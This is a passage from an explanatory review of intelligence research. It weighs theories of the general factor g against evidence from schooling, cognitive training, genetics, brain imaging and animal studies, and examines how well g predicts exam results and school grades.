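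Stronger evidence for mutualism comes from following people over time. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017), Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested the vocabulary and reasoning of 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. If g drives development, changes in g should make both abilities grow together. Cattell's investment theory holds that people use reasoning to acquire knowledge, so reasoning should help vocabulary more than the reverse. Mutualism predicts that each ability helps the other grow. Consistent with this, people with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary.

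Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8, tested three times. They also simulated data sets of similar size and found that their method would almost always have identified a rival model if that model had been true. But neither study changed anyone's vocabulary to see whether reasoning improved, so something else, such as a good school, could have improved both. And a link between two abilities does not show that such links produce all the correlations among dozens of tests.

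Researchers have also compared how well the models fit scores from a single testing. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues fitted a network to the WAIS-III, another version of the Wechsler test, and it fit the correlations better than a model with g above the broad abilities. But they had first removed the links that were not statistically significant, so the comparison favors the network unless it also fits a new sample. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (2024) considers whether networks could also explain why bifactor models fit better than higher-order ones. If so, that would be another reason not to take the better fit as evidence that g acts on tests directly.

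Tests of process overlap theory have been less favourable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap*, tried to separate shifting (switching between tasks) and inhibition (suppressing an automatic response) from everything else that affects performance on executive tasks. What the executive tasks had in common explained most of the link between working memory and fluid ability, while shifting and inhibition explained little. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* also found only weak and inconsistent links between executive processes and fluid ability. General processing speed had a somewhat stronger link, as Jensen would have expected, but it was still modest. Kovacs and Conway can reply that researchers have measured the wrong executive processes, but their theory is hard to refute until they name the right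 ones.

More than one of these accounts may be right. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues combine several in one model, in which abilities help each other grow, some (such as working memory) have more influence than others, and each test draws on several abilities. This is plausible, since it would be strange if abilities never helped each other or if any test measured only one. But a model with so many parts can fit almost any table of correlations, so testing it requires changing one ability and measuring the effect on the others.

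## Schooling, training, genetic and brain studies of what lies behind g

Schooling changes people's abilities on a larger scale than any laboratory experiment could. A year of lessons improves a child's vocabulary and arithmetic, and if researchers can isolate that effect, they can see whether other abilities improve too. Training experiments and preschool programmes allow the same comparison on a smaller scale. Researchers use genetic, brain and animal studies to look instead for something physical that the tests might have in common.

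### How much a year of school adds

People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, partly because more able children stay in school longer. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 142 estimates from studies that tried to remove this selection effect.

Some studies compared people who had the same test score as children but then spent different lengths of time in education.

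Others used changes in schooling laws. In the 1960s, for example, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, one municipality at a time, so researchers could compare young men from places that had and had not made the change. Such a law affects only pupils who would otherwise have left early, so researchers divide the rise in average scores by the rise in average schooling to find the gain per extra year. If a reform adds 0.2 years to average schooling and 0.4 points to the average score, the gain is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 points. In Norway the gain was about 3.7 points per extra year.

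The remaining studies used birth-date cutoffs for school admission, which can put two children born a few days apart a full year apart in schooling. Researchers estimate how fast scores rise with age within a grade, and attribute any additional rise between grades to schooling. In a study of more than 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school raised scores on all 12 tests, by about twice as much as a year of age did.

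| Design | People | IQ points per extra year | After correction for publication bias | Average age at the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same childhood score, different schooling | 51,645 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 63 |
| Change in the law | 456,963 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 48 |
| Birthday cut-off | 107,204 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 10 |

The birthday studies give the largest gain but are the least informative about lasting ability. They tested children who were still at school, and nearly half of their tests covered material that schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no birthday study that followed children into adulthood.

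The studies that match people on childhood scores can credit education with differences that already existed. If two children both score 100 at age 10 and only one goes to university, that child was probably abler than the score showed, perhaps having had a bad day at the test. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this in data on British people born in 1970. They also corrected for a bias in the opposite direction, which arose because the adult numeracy test had only 23 possible scores and was too easy to register gains among the ablest. The estimated gain fell to 0.4 points per year of higher education.

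Changes to the legal school-leaving age give the best estimate of a lasting effect, because their timing does not depend on pupils' ability. The gain was about as large for people tested at 71 as for those tested at 18. However, the estimate applies to pupils who would have left school as early as they could, and may not hold for others.

### Whether schooling raises g

Higher test scores do not necessarily mean higher g. Spearman thought in 1927 that education mainly affects specific abilities and normally has little or no effect on g. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not check this because nearly all the studies they reviewed analysed separate tests. If schooling raises g, scores on each test should rise in proportion to that test's g loading.

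Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, made that check with 1,091 people from the Edinburgh area. Most of them had sat the same intelligence test at age 11, in a national survey in 1947, and all took ten varied tests at about 70. The researchers compared three models, each of which allowed for the score at age 11:

- Schooling raises g, and g raises every test.
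- Schooling raises g and also improves some tests directly.
- Schooling improves some tests directly and does not affect g.

The last model fitted best, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. In it, schooling improved scores on seven of the ten tests. The strongest link was with remembering a story, where each extra year of school was associated with a gain of about 2 points on the IQ scale. Schooling had no direct link with the other three tests, which all required people to hold a sequence in mind, such as repeating digits backwards.

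This is fair evidence that schooling did not raise these people's g, but they took the ten tests more than 50 years after leaving school, so an early effect on g could have faded. All three models also treat g as a common cause. None of them includes the possibility that a better vocabulary improves reasoning, as mutualism proposes, so comparing them cannot provide evidence against mutualism.

Studies of younger people disagree about whether schooling raises fluid ability. *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (Carlsson, Dahl and Rooth, 2012) compared 18-year-old Swedish men who took the army's tests on near-random dates. Those with more days of school did better on the crystallized tests but not on the fluid ones. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (2022), a study of 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, found that schooling raised working memory, crystallized ability and fluid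 ability by similar amounts. The studies may disagree because of the difference in age, or because the Swedish men differed by only a few days or weeks of schooling.

Gains on every kind of test would not prove that g had risen either. Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, point out that knowledge can improve performance on memory and reasoning tests by giving people better strategies, and that lessons demand more memory and reasoning than most jobs do. Schooling could therefore improve many abilities separately without raising g. The Flynn effect also shows that higher scores need not mean higher g, because the gains on subtests did not match their g loadings.

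### Training one ability

Training experiments are easier to interpret than studies of schooling, because the researchers decide who trains and what they practise. Most have trained working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, because it correlates strongly with fluid ability. Psychologists call improvement on similar tasks near transfer and improvement on quite different tasks far transfer.

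*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis of 87 studies of working-memory training. Compared with people who did some other activity, trained people improved by

- about 0.8 of a standard deviation (12 points on the IQ scale) on the tasks they had practised or nearly identical ones,
- about 0.3 (4 or 5 points) on other working-memory tasks,
- less than 0.1 (under 1.5 points) on verbal ability, nonverbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

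In the randomised trial *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, people aged 18 to 40 who trained their working memory online for six weeks improved on the training tasks, but did no better afterwards on tests of fluid ability than people who had trained their processing speed or had not trained at all. Scores on several tests rose in all three groups. People improve simply by taking a test twice, so a control group is needed to tell whether training helped. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a review of brain training for athletes, reaches the same conclusion, based on a study that combined many earlier meta-analyses.

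The four accounts predict different amounts of transfer, which can be calculated for three of them. Suppose training raises scores on one task by 0.8 of a standard deviation.

If the gain came through a common cause, scores on another test with the same g loading would also rise by 0.8. They rise by less than 0.1, so the training did not raise g. There could still be a single cause of g that a few weeks of practice do not change.

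In Thomson's sampling model, suppose training equally strengthens all the mental elements that a task uses. Another test should then improve in proportion to the share of elements it has in common with that task, which equals the correlation between the two. If they correlate 0.4 and the trained task improves by 0.8 standard deviations, the other test should improve by 0.32. The actual gain is less than a third of that. A defender of the model has to say that practice changes only the elements specific to one task, or that it teaches tricks instead of strengthening anything.

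In the main mutualism simulation, a lasting improvement in one of the 16 processes eventually raises each of the others by a sixth as much, which here would be 0.13. A gain of 0.13 after months is very hard to distinguish from a gain of under 0.1 after a few weeks, so the training results barely test mutualism.

The simulation also shows why school might succeed where training fails. Raising the capacity of one process by 1 unit raises each of the others by only about 0.2, but raising all 16 capacities by 1 unit raises every process by 4, because the improvements reinforce one another. Schooling likewise works on many abilities at once. But it also lasts for years, while a typical training study lasted about 10 hours, so any account would predict that schooling achieves more.

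Process overlap theory predicts far transfer if training strengthens the executive processes that different tests share. Training produced only a small gain even on other working-memory tasks, which suggests that it did little for those processes, so the result neither contradicts nor supports the theory.

### Gains that fade

Preschool programmes start earlier and last longer than laboratory training. *Changing priorities in the development of cognitive competence and school learning* describes two American programmes, Head Start for poor children and the Abecedarian project for children at risk of learning difficulties. Children gained up to 7 or 8 IQ points by the end of such programmes, but three years later only 1 or 2 points of the gain remained.

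Fading is common in other educational programmes too. *Timing Matters*, a paper on reading lessons, cites a meta-analysis of educational programmes, most of them in language or literacy. On average, 45% of the initial gain in cognitive skills persisted after 6 to 12 months, and 18% after one to two years. The preschool programmes kept a similar share of their gain, 1.5 of 7.5 points, or 20%.

The usual explanation for the fading gains is that the programmes taught skills useful for the test without raising g. Mutualism also predicts fading, because a temporary boost does not change the level an ability eventually reaches. If a child's vocabulary and reasoning would both settle at 10.7, a programme that pushes vocabulary up to 13 and then stops will raise reasoning a little for a while, but both will then drift back to 10.7. The gain would last only if the programme raised the child's capacity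 for vocabulary or the child's circumstances kept supporting the higher level.

The second possibility might explain why the gains from longer compulsory schooling last into old age. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that more education leads to more demanding jobs, which help to maintain the skills. Preschool programmes offer less of this support, and children who missed them start school soon afterwards and can catch up. So fade-out is weak evidence for deciding between a common cause and mutualism, though many people read it as support for a common cause.

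### Genes shared between tests

Twin studies gave the first evidence that different abilities depend partly on the same genes. Researchers correlate one twin's score on one test with the other twin's score on a different test. Suppose one twin's vocabulary correlates with the other's reasoning at 0.40 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. The gap of 0.15 therefore reflects half of the genetic contribution, so genes contribute about 0.30 to the correlation between vocabulary and reasoning.

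The genetic correlation expresses how far the same genetic differences affect both tests. If genes account for half of the variance on each test, it is

0.30 / √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.60

A value of 1 would mean that exactly the same genetic influences affect both tests.

This reasoning assumes that identical twins do not have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins in ways that affect their scores. Trzaskowski, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *DNA Evidence for Strong Genome-Wide Pleiotropy of Cognitive and Learning Abilities*, avoided this assumption by using 1.7 million DNA markers from about 2,500 unrelated people. They also found that largely the same genes influence general intelligence, reading and mathematics.

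de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, used much larger samples from UK Biobank, a health study of British adults. Between 11,263 and 331,679 people took each of seven short tests. The researchers estimated how strongly each of millions of DNA variants was associated with each test, and then whether the variants that went with higher scores on one test also tended to go with higher scores on another. All the genetic correlations were positive and averaged 0.53. The correlations between the test scores themselves averaged only 0.23, partly because measurement error lowers these but largely cancels out of a genetic correlation.

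Genetic g, a general factor fitted to the genetic correlations, accounted for 58% of the genetic variance on average, but the share varied widely.

| Test | Task | Share of genetic variance due to genetic g |
|---|---|---|
| Trail making | Alternate between numbers and letters in order | 95% |
| Tower rearranging | Count the moves needed to rearrange hoops on pegs | 73% |
| Symbol digit | Match symbols to numbers against the clock | 69% |
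| Matrices | Complete an abstract pattern | 68% |
| Verbal-numerical reasoning | Solve short word and number problems | 51% |
| Pairs matching | Remember where matching cards lie | 42% |
| Reaction time | Press a button when two cards match | 9% |

These percentages are shares of the genetic variance only. If the DNA variants accounted for 20% of the differences in scores on a typical test, genetic g would account for 58% of that 20%, or about 12% of all the differences.

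Reaction time has a loading of 0.31 on genetic g, which counts against the idea that g is nervous speed. If speed were the common cause, reaction time should share most of its genetic influences with the other tests, but with this loading it could explain only about a tenth of the genetic overlap among them. However, pressing a button may be a poor measure of nervous speed, since it depends on the hand as well as the brain.

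Other genetic studies also find substantial influences on test scores outside g. *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways* identified 76 genes whose estimated activity is related to all seven UK Biobank tests, and another 62 that affect individual tests independently of g. Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues (2026) divided the genetic influences on test scores into components for reaction time, fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge. According to PsyPost's *Specific cognitive abilities are highly heritable*, a meta-analysis found that specific abilities are about as heritable as general intelligence, and remain heritable after researchers remove g from the scores.

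### Why shared genes do not prove a shared mechanism

Although a gene comes before any ability it affects, genetic correlations between abilities don't establish a common cause, because a gene can be related to two abilities without acting on both.

In the two-process version of mutualism, each ability is raised by a quarter of the other's level. If a DNA variant raises the capacity for vocabulary by 4 units and has no effect on the capacity for reasoning, vocabulary ends up 4.3 units higher once the abilities have finished growing. Reasoning ends up 1.1 units higher, because the larger vocabulary raises it. A study of several hundred thousand people would associate the variant with both tests. If half of all variants acted only on vocabulary and the other half only on reasoning, the genetic correlation would still be 0.47.

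Thomson's model gives a similar result for a different reason. A genetic variant that affects one mental element will be related to every test that uses that element, even if no element is used by all tests.

Genetic data can distinguish these possibilities, at least in principle. If a variant acts through one general mechanism, its effects on the seven tests should be proportional to their loadings on genetic g. If it acts on vocabulary and spreads from there, its effect on vocabulary should be disproportionately large. De la Fuente and colleagues found 30 regions of DNA associated with genetic g, and only 3 of them had effects that were clearly out of proportion to the loadings.

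That favours a general mechanism, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the count alone. Regions qualify as associated with genetic g by having effects on many tests, which makes the expected pattern more likely to appear. Single variants also have tiny effects, and departures from the expected proportions are harder to detect than the effects themselves. Across the whole genome, 24 regions departed from the pattern, including one containing *APOE*, a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that their results help to constrain theories of g but do not settle its cause. All the participants were of European descent and lived in the UK, so the pattern may differ in other populations.

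### Brain size and brain networks

Nearly all the genetic influences on g must work through something other than brain size, an obvious candidate for a common cause. In the UK Biobank analysis, the genetic correlation between genetic g and total brain volume was 0.20, which means they share about 4% of their genetic variance.

Recent studies have focused on how brain regions connect. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, a meta-analysis of brain scans, found that 40% to 53% of the connections it measured were associated with g. These connections were spread across every lobe and both hemispheres, and more of them ran between lobes than within a single lobe.

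*The network architecture of general intelligence* (2026), a study of 831 adults by Aron Barbey and colleagues, found that g depended on several brain networks at once, weak connections between distant regions, and regions that coordinate the other networks. It also depended on a small-world layout, in which most links are local and a few long ones keep every region within a few steps of any other. Barbey's team argue that intelligence is a property of how the whole brain is organised.

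That last step is disputed. Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, describes research in which small-world layout and other whole-brain measures did not predict g, but the connections of particular regions did. Molloy, Taxali and colleagues (2025), in *Regional, But Not Brain-Wide, Graph Theoretic Metrics*, presented the same conclusion at a conference, and the two may well describe the same project. The studies link g to connections across much of the brain, but differ on whether one overall feature of the network sums them up.

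Such findings make a single brain region for g unlikely, but few researchers now believe in one. The findings do not show which of the four accounts is correct. A common cause such as efficient nerve signalling could affect the whole brain, and overlapping elements, or abilities that grew together, would also involve many regions. The coordinating regions in Barbey's study might carry out the executive processes described in process overlap theory, but the study did not test this. It is also correlational, as Petrova (2026) notes in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*, and years of demanding schooling or work could have shaped the connections.

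Brain injuries could provide better evidence about cause, because the damage comes before the change in ability. Jensen and Eysenck cited cases of damage to a single ability as evidence against Thomson, and these cases are also relevant to mutualism. In the 16-process simulation, if a person lost one process completely, each of the others would fall gradually from 12 to 10. Comparing tests from before and after the injury would reveal a fall of that size, but few patients have taken a full battery beforehand.

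### A general factor in animals

Animals have no schools, social classes or experience of taking tests, so these could not explain a general factor in mice or monkeys. Researchers can also run causal experiments by controlling an animal's upbringing or altering its brain.

According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, researchers have reported a general factor in mice, dogs, several primates and some birds, and it typically accounts for about 40% of the variance. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave a broad set of tasks to cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, and found that the results fitted a general factor that explained a small part of the variance on each task. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, chose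 pigeons because researchers often give them the same kinds of task as people and monkeys.

Other animal studies give less support for a general factor. *A Modular Mind?* cites a study that gave children and chimpanzees 15 kinds of physical and social problems and found that one factor was not enough to explain the differences among the chimpanzees. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, lists three earlier animal studies in which 26 of the 45 correlations between tasks were below 0.25.

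Small samples cause much of the trouble. Many of these studies tested fewer than 20 animals, and with 20 a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Factor analysis can also make such data look more orderly than they are. If 20 animals were given six unrelated tasks, the first component would usually account for about 30% of the variance by chance alone.

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, averaged 555 correlations between pairs of tasks instead of using factor analysis. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), less than half the figure of about 0.4 for people. Part of the difference must come from measurement, since a single session with a mouse is a much less reliable test than a Wechsler subtest. The positive correlation could also reflect hunger, boldness or stress, which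 affect how an animal does on almost any task. Researchers can say that animals' abilities tend to correlate positively, but not yet that animals have a g like the human one.

### Which accounts lose ground

None of this evidence rules out an entire account, but each line of it makes particular versions harder to defend. The common-cause account faces the most difficulty, because its best-known physical candidates, brain size and reaction speed, correlate too weakly with g to be the whole cause. However, a cause that nobody has identified is very hard to refute. Mutualism has avoided refutation more than it has gained support, because the links between abilities that it requires are so weak that most experiments could not detect them.

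| Evidence | Harder to hold | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | That higher scores must mean higher g | In the Scottish sample, gains were on particular tests |
| Working-memory training | Sampling, if practice strengthens all the elements a task uses | Transfer is far below the correlations between tests |
| Fade-out | Mutualism, if a temporary boost is supposed to spread and last | Most of the gain disappears within a few years |
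| Shared genes | Purely social explanations of the correlations | Genetic influences on different tests overlap |
| Reaction time and brain volume | A common cause in simple speed or brain size | Genetic correlations with g are only about 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Brain networks | A single brain region for g | Connections related to g are spread over every lobe |
| Animals | Explanations that rely entirely on schooling or culture | Correlations are positive, though weak, in other species |

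## How well g predicts school achievement

A test of g at age 11, however accurate, can predict exam results at 16 only if children's ranking on g stays much the same in between.

### Whether people keep their rank

*The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 205 studies that tested a total of 87,408 people at least twice. When 20-year-olds took tests again five years later, their two scores correlated 0.76 on average across all kinds of cognitive ability, and 0.80 for g.

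Young children's rankings on g change much more than older children's. The curve that Breit and colleagues fitted to the data implies that g scores five years apart correlate about 0.6 for 4-year-olds and nearly 0.8 for 11-year-olds, and the correlation barely rises after that. In adults, the rankings can last for decades. Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 took it again in old age, and the two scores correlated 0.67 after 59 years and 0.54 after 79 years.

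Plenty of individuals still move. If the correlation between IQs at 11 and 16 is 0.78, the change in a child's IQ has a standard deviation of

15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.78)) = 9.9 points

and an average size of about 8 points, though some of that is measurement error. Breit and colleagues take 0.80 as the minimum for decisions about one person, and children reach it only after the age of 7 and over short intervals. A score from age 8 is therefore a poor basis for placing a 14-year-old.

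### A test at 11 and examinations at 16

Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and educational achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children who took the Cognitive Abilities Test at 11 and their GCSEs, the national examinations in separate school subjects, at 16. The researchers extracted g from the ability test and a general factor from the GCSE results. The two factors correlated 0.81, sharing 66% of their variance. These figures exclude measurement error, so actual test scores would predict exam results less well.

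The link was weaker for individual subjects. The ability test's g accounted for 58.6% of the variance in mathematics (a correlation of 0.77), 48% in English (0.69) and 18.1% in art and design (0.43), the lowest of the 25 subjects.

Getting five GCSEs at grades A* to C was an important threshold for English pupils at the time. Of the children with average g at 11, 58% reached it, compared with 91% of those one standard deviation above average and 16% of those one standard deviation below.

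Girls and boys had the same average g, but girls did better in every subject except physics, and 61% of them reached the threshold, compared with 50% of boys. Girls' better verbal ability did not explain the gap. Something other than g must have helped them, and effort and behaviour are obvious candidates.

### Grades from teachers

The usual reference on intelligence and teacher-assigned grades is a 2015 meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues, which pooled 240 samples with 105,185 pupils. The correlation was 0.44, or 0.54 after correcting for measurement error and range restriction. A school that gives a real test should expect a correlation near 0.44, which accounts for about 19% of the variance in grades.

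The correlation was about the same for language grades as for mathematics and science grades. It was lower in primary school than later, and highest when the intelligence test mixed different kinds of task. *The Role of Need for Cognition and Its Interaction with Fluid Intelligence* points out that in Germany the correlation tends to be higher in primary school than later. German schools sort most pupils into separate types of school after the fourth year, which narrows the range of ability within each type and lowers the correlation among older pupils.

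Other summaries give similar or slightly lower figures. *The relative importance of intelligence and motivation as predictors of school achievement* (Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath, 2018) also found a correlation of 0.44, across 74 studies. *Types of Intelligence and Academic Performance* found 0.37 across 27 studies, with large differences between countries and between types of intelligence measure. The correlation has changed little in a century. Lewis Terman, who adapted Binet's test for American children, reported a correlation of 0.48 with teachers' rankings.

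### Why examinations are easier to predict than grades

Studies cited in *Does Students' Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship Between Socio-Economic Status* found correlations of 0.61 to 0.77 between g and standardised achievement tests, well above the 0.44 for grades. Duckworth, Quinn and Tsukayama (2012) explain the gap by arguing that intelligence helps pupils learn and solve problems without formal teaching, which is useful in a test. Self-control, they argue, helps pupils study, finish their homework and behave well in class, which teachers take into account when grading. Two longitudinal studies of middle-school pupils supported this explanation.

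In *What grades and achievement tests measure*, Borghans, Golsteyn and colleagues (2016) compared the same links in three samples. Their personality measures varied by sample and covered traits such as conscientiousness and self-esteem.

| Sample | IQ and achievement tests | IQ and grades | Personality and achievement tests | Personality and grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils at a Dutch secondary school | .38 | .11 | .29 | .26 |
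| British people born in 1970 | .51 | .34 | .45 | .43 |
| Americans aged 14 to 21 in 1979 | .70 | .46 | .41 | .31 |

In all three samples, IQ correlated more strongly with tests than with grades. But personality did not correlate more strongly with grades than with tests in any of them, which counts against the idea that grades simply reflect more personality. Grades may also be a noisier measure, since teachers mark to different standards, but noise alone would lower every correlation in the same proportion. In the British sample, the correlation with IQ was a third lower for grades than for tests, while the correlation with personality was only 3% lower. In the American sample, the correlation with IQ was a third lower and the correlation with personality a quarter lower. Both explanations therefore seem partly right.

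The Dutch correlation of 0.11 is a poor guide to the usual size of the link between IQ and grades. All 347 pupils came from the top two of the school's three tracks, the IQ measure was eight matrix puzzles, and the grades were from age 13, about two years before the other measures.

### Whether ability tests and achievement tests differ

The correlation between g and achievement tests is high, but some of it might come from measuring the same knowledge twice. Ability tests and school examinations both contain vocabulary and arithmetic.

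Kaufman, Reynolds and colleagues (2012), in *Are cognitive g and academic achievement g one and the same g?*, compared the general factor from a cognitive battery with the general factor from tests of reading, writing and mathematics. They used two American norm samples, one of 2,520 people aged 4 to 19 and one of 4,969 people aged 5 to 19. The two factors correlated 0.86 on average in the smaller sample and 0.80 in the larger one, for an overall average of 0.83. Across age groups the correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, so the two factors were not identical in any group. The correlation was above 0.85 in every group of teenagers over 13 and mostly 0.80 or lower in younger children.

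The two factors are therefore closely related but distinct. The study cannot show how well one predicts the other, because people took both kinds of test at about the same age. The two kinds of test also overlapped. Kaufman and colleagues counted several subtests from one achievement battery, including listening comprehension and oral expression, as measures of cognitive ability because they fitted better in that category. Tests of knowledge, such as general information, were among the best measures of cognitive g.

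The jangle fallacy, a term the American statistician Truman Kelley used in the 1920s, is the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* applies the term to ability and achievement tests, and argues that education researchers could use ordinary school test scores to take account of g. Ackerman (2022), in *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*, notes that no question measures pure reasoning or pure knowledge, since defining a word takes memory and a reasoning puzzle needs some content. He thinks the limited data suggest that knowledge-heavy tests predict success at school better than tests of reasoning or memory processes do. We would expect this if part of the correlation comes from content that the tests share with schoolwork.

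Shared content between IQ tests and school tests cannot explain all of the correlation between them. Borghans and colleagues measured IQ in the British sample with abstract matrix puzzles, which schools do not teach, and scores still correlated 0.51 with achievement tests and 0.34 with grades. The Cognitive Abilities Test contains no drawing, yet it predicted results in art and design. But these correlations are well below 0.81, and it is uncertain how much of the difference comes from shared content.

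Teachers already have years of marks for an 11-year-old, and those marks also predict later examination results. The practical value of an ability test therefore depends on its incremental validity, meaning how much it improves a forecast that already uses the marks. A high correlation like 0.81 does not measure that improvement.

*Quantile Regression of Cognitive Ability and Achievement Inequality* (Helal and Wai, 2026) compared 5,277 Arkansas pupils tested before the COVID-19 pandemic with 5,061 tested after it. The correlation between an ability test and an achievement test fell from 0.72 to 0.46. This is some evidence that the two tests do not measure exactly the same thing, because if they did, disrupted lessons should not have weakened the correlation. The link between ability and achievement weakened most among the lowest achievers. At the 10th percentile of achievement, one standard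 deviation more ability went with 0.68 of a standard deviation more achievement before the pandemic and 0.31 after it. At the 90th percentile, the figures were 0.49 and 0.42.

The earlier group took the achievement test a year before the ability test, while the later group took both in the same school year. Tests taken closer together usually correlate more strongly, so the schedule probably did not cause the drop. Still, the comparison covers only two cohorts in one part of one state, and they may have differed in ways other than the pandemic.

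### University admissions tests

American universities began using intelligence tests in admissions around 1920. By 1924, according to Ackerman, 60% of universities in a survey had adopted them, and scores typically correlated 0.4 to 0.5 with university grades.

The two main American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, are officially tests of academic skills, but they measure g to a large degree. In 2004 the psychologists Meredith Frey and Douglas Detterman found that SAT scores correlated 0.82 with g as measured by a battery of military aptitude tests.

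Many universities stopped requiring the tests during the pandemic, and some have since brought them back. Dartmouth College did so in 2024, after four of its professors analysed its students' results. SAT scores alone explained about 22% of the variance in first-year grades (a correlation of 0.47), and high-school grades alone explained about 9% (a correlation of 0.30).

Dartmouth's figures probably understate the predictive value of high-school grades elsewhere. Nearly everyone it admits had excellent grades, so those grades hardly distinguish one student from another. Admission also narrows the range of SAT scores, and the correlation of 0.47 would probably be higher among all applicants. At a university that admits students with a wider range of high-school grades, the grades could well be as good a predictor as the test.

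Students from richer families score higher on the SAT on average, so critics call it a wealth test. The SAT's correlation with g does not refute them, because g scores are also related to family income. But a test that measured only wealth would not be expected to predict grades among students from similarly wealthy families.

A test should add the most information when earlier marks are hard to interpret. In *From Incremental Validity to Decision Utility*, Pedraja-Rejas and colleagues (2026) propose concentrating tests on such cases, for example when pupils move to a new kind of school or have had little chance to learn the material.

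### What broad abilities add

Total scores don't show whether a pupil is stronger in words or in abstract reasoning. Two recent meta-analyses used correlations published in test manuals to examine whether this difference matters.

Hajovsky, Niileksela and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Consensus Model of Cognitive–Reading Achievement Relations Using Meta-Structural Equation Modeling*, analysed 49,959 correlations from 137 test batteries. In their model, g affects reading only through the broad abilities. Vocabulary and general knowledge had a large effect on reading comprehension. The ability to distinguish and combine sounds mattered most for reading made-up words, which pupils have to sound out. Visual ability had no consistent link with reading. Broad abilities and basic reading skills together explained 55% of the variance in reading comprehension.

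Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive-Mathematics Relations*, did the same for mathematics using more than 47,000 correlations from 122 test batteries. Fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge were among the most consistent predictors. Basic skills such as number sense also predicted harder ones such as solving word problems.

Earlier reviews seem to disagree about the size of the contribution. Hajovsky and colleagues describe one from 2018, by Zaboski and colleagues, in which g correlated 0.76 with reading comprehension, and knowledge correlated 0.45 with it after the removal of g. A 2020 review by Bryan and Mayer found a correlation of 0.85 between knowledge and reading and writing, without removing g. The two results are compatible. In the samples of Kaufman and colleagues, knowledge loaded 0.86 on g, which leaves a part unrelated to g with a loading of √(1 − 0.86²) =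 0.51. The whole correlation between knowledge and reading comprehension should then be about

0.86 × 0.76 + 0.51 × 0.45 = 0.88

which is close to 0.85. On these figures g explains 58% of the variance in reading comprehension and knowledge adds another 20%. No other broad ability added a consistent share. Knowledge is also where the overlap with school tests is greatest, since a vocabulary test and a reading test both depend on knowing words.

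A profile of broad abilities might be more useful for teaching than for predicting achievement. In *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement*, Frey and Niileksela (2026) give the example of two pupils who are bad at mathematics, one because of weak reasoning and the other because of missed teaching, and who need different help. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether pupils do better when teachers choose help based on such profiles.

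### Motivation, conscientiousness and family background

Motivation correlated 0.27 with school achievement in the meta-analysis by Kriegbaum and colleagues, and only 0.17 with intelligence. Because motivation and intelligence overlap so little, most of what motivation predicts is new information. From the three correlations, intelligence alone explains 19% of the variance in achievement, and the two together explain

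(0.44² + 0.27² − 2 × 0.44 × 0.27 × 0.17) / (1 − 0.17²) = 23%

so motivation adds about 4 percentage points.

Conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and hard-working, also adds to the prediction of grades. Friedrich and Schütz (2023), in *Predicting School Grades*, studied 3,775 German pupils in their last year of school to see whether hard work can make up for lower intelligence. Conscientious pupils got better grades at every level of intelligence, but in biology, mathematics and German their advantage was larger among more intelligent pupils. Intelligence was therefore more strongly linked to grades among conscientious pupils in those subjects. In English, the strength of the link did not differ with conscientiousness.

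Family background is harder to separate from ability. If a measure of parents' income and education correlates 0.3 with both achievement and intelligence, as is typical, the calculation used for motivation gives family background an extra 3 percentage points. Its influence on children could be larger than its contribution to the forecast, because the ability score may already reflect part of that influence. In Arkansas before the pandemic, pupils who qualified for free or cheaper school meals scored 0.43 of a standard deviation lower on the ability test at the median. Parents pass on genes as well as books and money, so the gap alone does not show how much of the difference the home environment caused.

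### Which way the influence runs

A correlation between ability and achievement could arise because able children learn more, because learning makes children better at ability tests, or both. Extra schooling raises ability test scores, so learning must have some effect on them. Mutualism predicts influence in both directions.

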